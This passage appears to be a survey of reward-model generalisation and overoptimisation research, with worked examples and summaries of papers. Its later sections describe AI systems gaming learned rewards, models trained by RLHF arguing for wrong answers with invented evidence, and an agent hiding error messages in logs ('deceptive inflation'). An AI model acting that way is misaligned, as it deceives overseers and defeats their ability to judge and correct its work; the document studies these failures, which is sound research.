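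Defenders of the comparison can answer that a system doesn't have to maximise how strongly its concepts respond. Someone who wants a good friendship doesn't look for whoever most strongly triggers their sense of friendship, and the image that most excited the brain's face detectors might look bizarre too. On this view, the comparison supports limited optimisation, because a system that proposes ordinary plans and uses learned values to choose among them would avoid much of the danger.

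Faces are also an unusually favourable case because people recognise them almost perfectly. Grace once came across a face made of neon green goo, which anyone can see is a mistake. But the people who label training data may approve a complicated plan that looks wonderful and is awful, and a model that learns their labels perfectly will approve it too.

### What language models know about values

Language models offer more direct evidence than faces, because people can ask them about values. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that these models have made one part of the problem easier than researchers at Yudkowsky's institute expected. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a person who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out, because the wish doesn't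 mention her health or much else that matters. OpenAI's GPT-4, which Barnett discusses, usually interprets such requests correctly and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

Barnett claims that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's, so that the model could soon serve as an adequate utility function. He distinguishes this from the claim that an AI system merely understands human values internally, since such a system could still lie or stay silent. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value.

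Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the hard part is shaping what a system prefers, and complex values make this harder because developers have more to instill. Another participant compared Barnett's proposal to phoning a random stranger and asking what is good, an instruction that is just as short but that nobody thinks solves much. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger lacks the context and time to assess every decision, while a language model built into the system would share the system's knowledge and keep up with it.

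The participants also disagreed about how to tell predicting a preference from having one. One of Barnett's defenders asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences. A critic conceded that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but said the real test was whether they would still do so under much stronger optimisation. He would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models resist jailbreaks without separate filters on their inputs and outputs.

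How much this dispute matters depends on how developers use the model. If a planner picks whichever outcome a language model rates highest, then by design, what the model knows about human values determines what the planner prefers. But the planner is then searching for descriptions that get high ratings, as in the search for the most face-like image. If developers instead train a system to get high ratings, it may learn a different goal that happened to lead to high ratings during training.

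Barnett measures reliability against an ordinary person's judgement, which he considers the standard the earlier arguments implied. Critics answer that a model's sensible replies to familiar dilemmas do not show that its concept of value is safe to optimise strongly. A model may know that one should call an ambulance for a woman in labour but, like most people, be unable to say which of two radically different civilisations would be better.

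### Tests on unfamiliar languages, tasks and answers

The judgements that reward models learn transfer across languages to a useful degree. *Relic* (2025) cites earlier findings that reward models trained on English comparisons often work in other languages without further training, and attributes this to the multilingual knowledge of the language models they are built from. It also finds that reward models are often unreliable in Indic languages with little training data. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models do worse outside English. In *CroCo* (2026), two newer models beat earlier baselines at picking the better of two answers in a benchmark translated into 23 languages.

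Transfer to new kinds of task is less consistent. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained a *generative* reward model, which writes out an evaluation before giving its verdict, in three domains and then tested it on chat and creative writing. On ordinary chat, the model chose the better answer 61.0% of the time, but it had already done so 59.4% of the time before the training. A more conventional training method lowered that figure to 58.1%. The conventional method did better when the model compared two pieces of creative writing, scoring 67.7% against 65.0% for the new method.

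Results are better for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. *MemReward* (2026) trained a program to predict rewards on ten benchmarks, then used its predictions to train language models on three others, which cover mathematics and everyday social and physical reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.23 points lower than one trained with the true rewards, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 points lower. Repeated runs of the smaller model varied by about 2 points, so its gap is well within that variation. Success on these tasks is weak evidence that predicted rewards would work where values are contested.

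Small changes to familiar answers can also reduce accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompts and answers. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced this to 65.7%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. The survey also reports research in which scores varied much more on unfamiliar data. If that variation is error, it can bias optimisation towards unfamiliar answers. For example, if a system compares 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar answers of equal quality, and the scores of the unfamiliar ones have twice the standard deviation, the highest score will almost always belong to an unfamiliar answer.

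Scores drop more on harder benchmarks, though the format explains part of the drop. *RewardBench 2* (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models, mostly on prompts they had not seen, and asked them to pick the best of four answers. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which offered only two. If a model scores the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it would score the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. The change of format alone could account for a drop of about 17 points.

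The test closest to optimisation selects cases on which reward models disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, rewrote 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks to make them less familiar and collected five answers to each from various language models. For every pair of the ten reward models tested, they picked the ten cases on which the two disagreed most. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the resulting 450 cases. The best reward model agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%.

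When two reward models rank a pair of answers differently, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the agreement rates necessarily average about 50%. They rank the models against one another and do not show how often a typical model errs on new requests. Still, the ranking differed considerably from that of RewardBench 2, where the model that came last here had done much better. One of the two models that performed well across languages in *CroCo* agreed with the judge only 37.6% of the time. Good results on a fixed set of unfamiliar questions therefore do not guarantee good results on the cases where reward models differ most, and optimisation tends to lead to cases that the model in use overrates.

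Each of these tests needs a person, a stronger model or an answer key to determine which answer is better, so none of them can measure accuracy on outcomes that nobody can judge.

### Inferring values from other values

A person's behaviour reveals values for only some outcomes, and a learned function can match all of those while being wrong about the rest. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalisation problem* in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). The problem grows as systems become more capable, because they can bring about more of the outcomes that the person's behaviour never covered. De Font-Reaulx addresses it using cases where people confidently judge each other's values without any relevant examples. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, for instance, but is sure that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom.

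Statistical prediction works when there are precedents. Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from the habits of millions of other listeners. For a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe, there may be no comparable records. De Font-Reaulx proposes using the fact that people value many things as means to something else. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary utility function can represent that she values both vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

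His formula adds the value an outcome has in itself to the value of its effects. In simplified form it is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum over effects x of [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)],

where r(o) is the intrinsic value of outcome o and the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks vaccination reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is then worth 6 as a means. If she dislikes the injection itself by 1, its total value is 5. The same calculation covers outcomes she has never considered. If a new industrial process would give thousands of people a fatal lung disease, a system that knows how she values life and health can infer that she would oppose it.

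This makes judging a complicated outcome partly a matter of predicting its effects on things people already value. A capable system may be very good at such predictions, and may even be better than the person. If someone smokes because they falsely believe it is harmless, de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should follow their actual preference or the one they would have if they knew the facts.

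The method also needs to start from the right basic values, which behaviour can leave ambiguous. Miriam might get vaccinated to avoid flu or because her employer requires it. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but they lead to opposite predictions if the employer drops the rule and flu remains a danger to her. The system must also know r(o), and an unfamiliar outcome may contain something people would value, or hate, for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as the judgement they would make if they encountered it, which assumes that there is a single such judgement.

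### Where human concepts diverge

An argument known as "the tails come apart" challenges that presupposition. It starts from the effect behind regressional Goodhart, which is that the option with the most of one quality usually isn't the option with the most of another, even if the two are strongly correlated. Suppose two normally distributed measures of a good life have a correlation of 0.8. Among ten lives, the best by the first measure averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on that measure and 1.2 on the second. Among a million lives, the figures are 4.9 and 3.9. The best life by the second measure also averages about 4.9 on that measure, so choosing by the first measure when the second is correct loses about 1 standard deviation, compared with about 0.3 among ten lives.

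Somebody could in principle find out which measure is correct in that example, but the deeper version of the argument is that human concepts may have no correct measure. People use "wellbeing" to mean pleasure, getting what one wants, or having real friendships and achievements. These mostly go together in ordinary life, so nobody has had to decide which of them the word refers to. The table compares them on two ordinary changes and two extreme ones.

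| Change in someone's life | Pleasure | Getting what one wants | Real friendships and achievements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a long illness | Better | Better | Better |
| Losing a close friend | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Permanent artificial bliss, against their wishes | Far better | Far worse | Far worse |
| New desires that only counting grass can satisfy | About the same | Far better | Far worse |

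A model trained on the first two rows could fit them perfectly by learning any of the three concepts or a mixture of them. Asking people about the last two rows might not resolve the ambiguity, because their answers could vary with the description, the order of the questions or the arguments they had heard. A system that inferred values from other values would have the same problem, because it would need to know which of the three columns people care about for its own sake.

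Grace's idea of a region of human values suggests that several answers are acceptable and that it doesn't greatly matter which one a system learns. That seems right for many disagreements about how to weigh familiar goods. But the choice can matter a great deal if the system maximises, because an outcome that is ideal under one column of the table can be terrible under another. One response is to rate each outcome by the *least* favourable of the plausible concepts. Both extreme changes in the table then count as far worse, and recovery from illness still counts as better. The system gives up some outcomes that might have been excellent, and it still depends on someone having listed the right concepts. The rule isn't needed to identify many disasters, such as the killing of a city's inhabitants, because they are very bad under all three columns.

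### Which extrapolations the evidence supports

The experiments support applying familiar standards to the same kinds of answers in other widely used languages and to new problems with checkable solutions. They give weaker support for applying those standards to unfamiliar kinds of writing and conversation. It is also reasonable to infer that people would object to a new threat to something they already value, though the evidence for this comes mainly from how well people understand each other. None of this evidence supports trusting whichever unfamiliar outcome a model scores highest.

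A model that is accurate enough for one use can be useless for another. Suppose a model approves 95% of good plans and rejects 95% of bad ones. If it is used to screen a million plans from a cautious base policy and 1% of them are bad, only about 0.05% of the plans it approves will be bad. If it is used to search a million strange plans of which only 1% are good, about 84% of those it approves will be bad. Both figures assume that the plans were not selected for being overrated by the model, but a search for the highest score favors overrated plans.

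## Experiments in which the true utility is known

To test a learned utility on unfamiliar outcomes, researchers need to know which outcomes are really better. Asking people is slow and expensive, and their judgements may be wrong. Researchers therefore often treat a gold model's scores as the true utility, because they can score any number of answers with it and see when optimisation starts to make the answers worse. Other experiments use an answer key or the exact reward of a simulated environment instead.

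### The first overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true utility. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

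At first both scores rose. As optimisation continued, the reward model's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. Two curves fitted the gold score's gain over the base policy well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection, and

d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises, and β describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The table shows how to read the curves, using invented values of α = 1 for both methods and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

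| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) = 2.5 | d = e^(α/β − 1) ≈ 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

In this example, best-of-n does best with about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates the gain is still 1.16, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. Drawing candidates takes enough compute to prevent most of the damage. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in the OpenAI runs. If the curve held that far, a run would lose its whole gain after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

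Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain or do the same damage, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked at a larger divergence and reached a higher value. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 even the larger reward models hardly beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

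In these runs, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score for a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors would not make the gold score fall, so the fall is evidence that the reward model's errors are of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

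This suggests collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. If developers retrain the reward model k times along the way, and each round follows the same curve, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

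### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Some newer training methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, adjusts the policy directly to make it more likely to produce the preferred answers. The comparisons still determine an implicit learned utility, which the policy can exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimisation with DPO and two similar methods, in models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

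The pattern also appears when an answer key defines the true utility. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions earned more reward while its answers got worse. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Of 320 questions it was tested on before and after training, the model answered 141 correctly only before and 4 correctly only after. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

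The 2022 experiments found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, a law that links gains to both comparisons and divergence.

### Judges that reason before choosing

Some reward models are language models that give their verdict as text, and developers can train them to reason in writing first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the reward models most accurate on a fixed set of examples are also the best to train against, using creative writing, which has no answer key.

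Their gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more votes. It picked that story in 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used its verdicts on about 21,800 pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. *Direct* judges answered only "A" or "B" and learned by imitating those verdicts. *Reasoning* judges generated reasoning before answering and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

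Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than direct judges at every size. Each judge then trained a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose between them, and DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. Every ten steps, the gold model compared the policy's stories with others to give the policy an Elo rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

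Under the gold model, direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, with the smallest policy as the exception. Their policies' best ratings were 126 points higher on average, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In three of the eight settings, the difference was within the uncertainty of the ratings, which does not include variation between repeated training runs.

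In one clear case of overoptimisation, a policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 on that judge's scale between steps 320 and 460, but fell from 803 to 501 on the gold model's. Policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their best and last ratings, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

More accurate versions of the same judge did not always produce better policies either. The researchers saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time and the version from step 300 agreed 82.3% of the time, but the step 250 version produced the better policy.

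A possible explanation is that accuracy measures how often a judge errs, but not whether its errors push the policy in a particular direction. Suppose one judge errs at random on 20% of pairs, while another errs on only 10% but always in favour of stories that open with a dream. The first judge's errors only slow learning down, while the second judge's errors teach the policy to open every story with a dream. Raychev and colleagues could not measure whether something like this caused their result. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse to train against.

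The judge's size mattered more consistently than whether it reasoned. Larger direct judges trained better policies even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Under reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. Of the four policies, the one with 8 billion parameters reached the highest rating, at around step 130, and then declined. The one with 4 billion peaked at around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. But in the OpenAI experiments, policy size had hardly affected the divergence at which the gold score peaked. Those experiments located the peak by divergence rather than by training step, and a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

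A stronger penalty for leaving the starting policy did not always help. With a direct judge, weakening the penalty by a factor of 50 raised the best gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. The runs with the stronger penalty had too little optimisation, so developers who set the penalty only out of caution could miss most of the available improvement.

The ranking of the judges may also depend on the choice of gold model, which was a direct judge from the same family of models. When a different, larger language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose the stories from models trained by direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

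### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

A common remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Developers can average the scores, or combine them *pessimistically* by taking the lowest one or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which both approaches reduced overoptimisation. In the subtitle of one of the cited papers, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

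Averaging reward models cannot remove the errors they share. Suppose true utility has a variance of 1 and each model's error also has a variance of 1. As in the earlier case of normal errors, an outcome's expected true utility is then half its score. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that fraction to 83%. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five raises it only to 63%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

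Pessimism fails in the same way. In the town-planning example, suppose three reward models give green space weights of 2, 1.9 and 1.8, and quiet weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. All three fit the residents' choices perfectly. They score the noisy parkland plan at 20, 18 and 16, so even the lowest score is far above the 6 they give the familiar plan. Adding one model with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would prevent the mistake, because it would score the new plan at −10. But models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons may all err in the same direction. An ensemble therefore protects against unfamiliar outcomes only where its members disagree about them.

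### Training against every plausible utility

Instead of relying on a few reward models to disagree, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the learned one under the base policy. Their method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these functions. It builds on the chi-squared guarantee described earlier and strengthens it. If u is the rise in learned utility, and both utilities have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, then

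rise in true utility ≥ r × u − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence − u²).

Subtracting u² improves the guarantee because part of the change in behaviour went into raising the learned utility, and only the rest can do hidden harm. For a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a rise of 0.8 in the learned utility, the guaranteed true gain is 0.28, compared with 0.25 under the earlier formula.

The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes reaches. Elsewhere, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, and the worst case has no limit. Even within that range, the result can be extremely sensitive to r. Suppose familiar town plans have an average utility of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the base policy proposes the noisy parkland plan once in a billion times. A policy that always proposes it raises the learned utility by 15. Among familiar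 plans the correlation is exactly 1, and with that value the formula gives a true gain of 15. Including the rare plan lowers the correlation to 0.9999998, a difference no realistic sample would reveal, and the formula then correctly allows for a loss of 5.

Liu, Sun and Zheng report that, in five simulated environments, their method had better worst-case returns than the chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and its results varied less when they changed the correlation. The tests included other reward functions besides a single faulty one, but these still had to match it to a known degree on the base policy's behaviour.

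### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a multiple of its uncertainty. The uncertainty combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among human annotators (simulated in the experiments). If the multiplier is 1, an action with an estimated value of 8 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 2, while an action with an estimated value of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 2.5 and is preferred.

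In the main test, a program moves around a 10 × 10 grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Three traps also give points, although the designer doesn't want the program to visit them. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard method visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's method 274 times, which is 93.6% fewer. Mean reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Some of that fall is intended, because the traps supplied most of the reward. But a mean of 1.2 suggests that the program seldom reached the 10-point goal under Singha's method. In another comparison on a grid of the same size, Singha's method visited the traps 10 times and an ordinary method 141 times, so the counts are hard to interpret.

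The formula can also favor disastrous actions, because dividing a negative value by more than 1 brings it closer to zero. An action with an estimated value of −8 and an uncertainty of 3 scores −2, so it beats an action with an estimated value of −3 and an uncertainty of 0.2, which scores −2.5. Singha proves that the score behaves well only for non-negative values.

These grid experiments barely tested the program in unfamiliar situations, because it was trained and scored on the same grid and had hundreds of episodes in which to encounter the traps. The method also assumes that the reward is most wrong where the estimates or the annotators disagree most, an assumption that fails when they confidently make the same mistake.

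### Repairing a faulty reward

Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and Emma Brunskill try to correct an imperfect utility function in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, whereas the remedies so far are meant to work with one. Their method starts with a hand-written reward function and trains a policy on it. It then collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and that of a *reference policy*, which may be mediocre, learns a correction to the reward function from them, and repeats.

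When a comparison contradicts the reward function, the algorithm can fit the comparison by either raising the reward for the preferred behaviour or lowering it for the rejected behaviour. It favours lowering, since most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. Without this bias, the correction sometimes raised the reward for the reference policy's bad behaviour.

The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments with known true rewards. In one, a fleet of self-driving cars earned reward for high average speed and learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that other cars could not merge. In another, an insulin controller sacrificed the patient's health to save money. The other two involved pandemic lockdowns and watering tomatoes. After the first round of comparisons, no competing method did significantly better in any environment, and the repaired rewards eventually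 led to policies that beat the reference policy in all four. Two competing methods that used an ensemble's disagreement to choose which behaviours to compare usually needed more comparisons.

This method goes further outside the original data than the others, because each round collects comparisons of the newly optimised policy's behaviour. The tests included larger environments, such as the pandemic simulator, which describes each situation with 312 numbers. When the researchers optimised the repaired rewards for longer, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments. In the insulin environment it eventually deteriorated, which shows that a repair can be good enough for one amount of optimisation but fail under more.

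Apart from random noise in its choices, the simulated judge could evaluate every new behaviour correctly, which a person could not do when comparing two lockdown policies that each have thousands of consequences.

### Limits of the design

A gold model is also a learned utility and has its own errors. Gao and colleagues give the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the answer was a sponge, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. With 30,000, the answer was a pothole, described as "a structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored this wrong answer higher than the right one, at 0.55. In one of the creative-writing runs, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. A rising gold score can mean that the policy has learned to exploit both the proxy and the gold model.

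Reward models learn from the gold model's labels and often share its architecture or family, so their errors are likely to resemble the gold model's more than a person's. Gao and colleagues list this correlation as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. Where the errors overlap, the experiments understate the harm, because they count only errors that the gold model does not make.

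The gold model's choices are also more consistent than a person's. Some experiments add errors by reversing a share of these choices at random, but random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, whereas people make the same mistakes repeatedly. People can also be deceived. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the people judging it approved. A gold model that scores written answers cannot reproduce this problem, because the text is the whole outcome and the model's score is by definition the true utility.

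The optimisers in these experiments are much weaker than the ones that cause most concern. The largest best-of-n search covered 60,000 candidates, so it would have had about a 0.006% chance of drawing an answer that the base policy produces once in a billion times. Reinforcement learning can go further, but the policies in the 2022 experiments had at most 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that policies strong enough to manipulate the reward model would cause abrupt changes that break the smooth curves.

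## Experiments on unaided human judgement

People can approve outcomes that are worse than they look. In 2017, a simulated robot hand fooled human judges by placing itself between the camera and a ball. The researchers could check where the hand really was, so they were able to fix the problem by adding lines to the scene to help people judge depth. When a bad outcome is too complex for anyone to check, evaluators may keep approving it.

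### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. The experiments used two tasks with answer keys. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program.

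Thirty-five hired evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and never saw the same question twice.

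| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. After training, evaluators in the first setting did worse than chance. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. It also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people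 far less often.

A partial replication casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code for the reading task cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not check its answers because it did not see the story.

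Chandna and colleagues restored the text that had been cut from the stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

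Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the replication posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting long texts is common, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators with no time to check it. A reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

The replication weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. But the measurements of the evaluators still show that people can become worse at judging a model's answers when the training reward cannot detect mistakes. That condition may be rare for questions about short stories, but it would hold for any outcome too complex for people to judge. Wen's reading model mostly lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, whereas a very capable system might know exactly what was wrong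 with an outcome and still gain from hiding it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training a model on feedback led to highly rated but less honest answers. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top rating. In a test about marketplace products, its answers contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements than before.

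### Evaluators who see part of an outcome

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models such failures mathematically. An evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator then chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, using the utility expected under that belief. Ordinary training does not distinguish the observation from the outcome, so the learned utility function reflects how good each outcome *appears*.

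In one example, an AI agent tries to install software. A failed attempt normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can suppress the message so that the log looks as if the agent had never tried. In the table, no attempt is worth 0, a failed attempt −5, and a failed attempt with a hidden error −6. The last two columns give the apparent value to an evaluator who assigns the stated probability to a clean log hiding a failure.

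| What happened | True value | Log | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 0 | Clean | −3 | −5.4 |
| Failure, error shown | −5 | Error | −5 | −5 |
| Failure, error hidden | −6 | Clean | −3 | −5.4 |

When the evaluator is 50% sure that a clean log hides a failure, hiding a failure looks better by 2 than showing it, although it is really worse by 1. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. If hiding a failure makes the outcome worse by r, the agent gains by hiding it whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r). Here r is 1, so the agent gains unless the evaluator's suspicion is at least about 83%.

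More suspicion creates a different problem. If the installation has only a 10% chance of working and success is worth 5, trying has an expected value of −4, so the agent should leave it alone. But at 90% suspicion, a clean log has an apparent value of −5.4, so the agent learns to make a visible attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This is *overjustification*, giving up real value to avoid looking worse than one is. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

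They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever training produces a policy that looks best but is not. The reason is an identity that holds for any policy:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose the best policy has a true value of 10 and an apparent value of 9, and the trained policy has a true value of 8 and an apparent value of 11. The overestimate minus the underestimate is −1 for the best policy and 3 for the trained one. Either the overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation, or true value has been sacrificed to shrink the underestimate, which is overjustification. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same outcome always produces the same observation.

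Evaluators could avoid the problem if they knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, because their estimates would then be right on average. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Training also changes the policy, so evaluators would have to keep adjusting how suspicious they were of it.

Another remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what evaluators believe. In four simulated tests, ordinary training failed every time, while a method given the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons reveal only the average value of these two outcomes. A learned utility that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed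 would fit the data perfectly and could lead the agent to suppress them. Developers would also have to find out what evaluators believe, and people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a case in which the *algorithm* observes only part of the situation and infers the rest from an imperfect model of the world. Its bound on the error in the learned utility includes a term that shrinks as people make more comparisons, plus a term from the imperfect model that remains however many comparisons they make.

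The second term stays bounded if mistakes about the hidden situation fade with time. The accumulated error is then at most the error added at each step times 1/(1 − α), where α reflects how slowly mistakes fade. This factor is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9. The guarantee requires α below 1, which rules out situations with two different permanent states, because the effects of confusing them never fade. It therefore does not cover irreversible harm that the algorithm cannot observe, though inference might still succeed in some of those cases.

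### Errors that more evaluators do not remove

Developers can ask several people to judge the same answer. This reduces errors that vary at random between people, but it can make shared errors worse. If every evaluator in the first setting of Wen's table had the same independent chance of approving any wrong answer, a majority vote of 25 would have approved 18% of the wrong answers before training, compared with 41% for a single evaluator. After training, the majority would have approved 94%, compared with 65% for a single evaluator. In reality, nearly everyone approves some wrong answers and few people approve others, so voting would probably change the rates less. It can still only help with answers that most people judge correctly.

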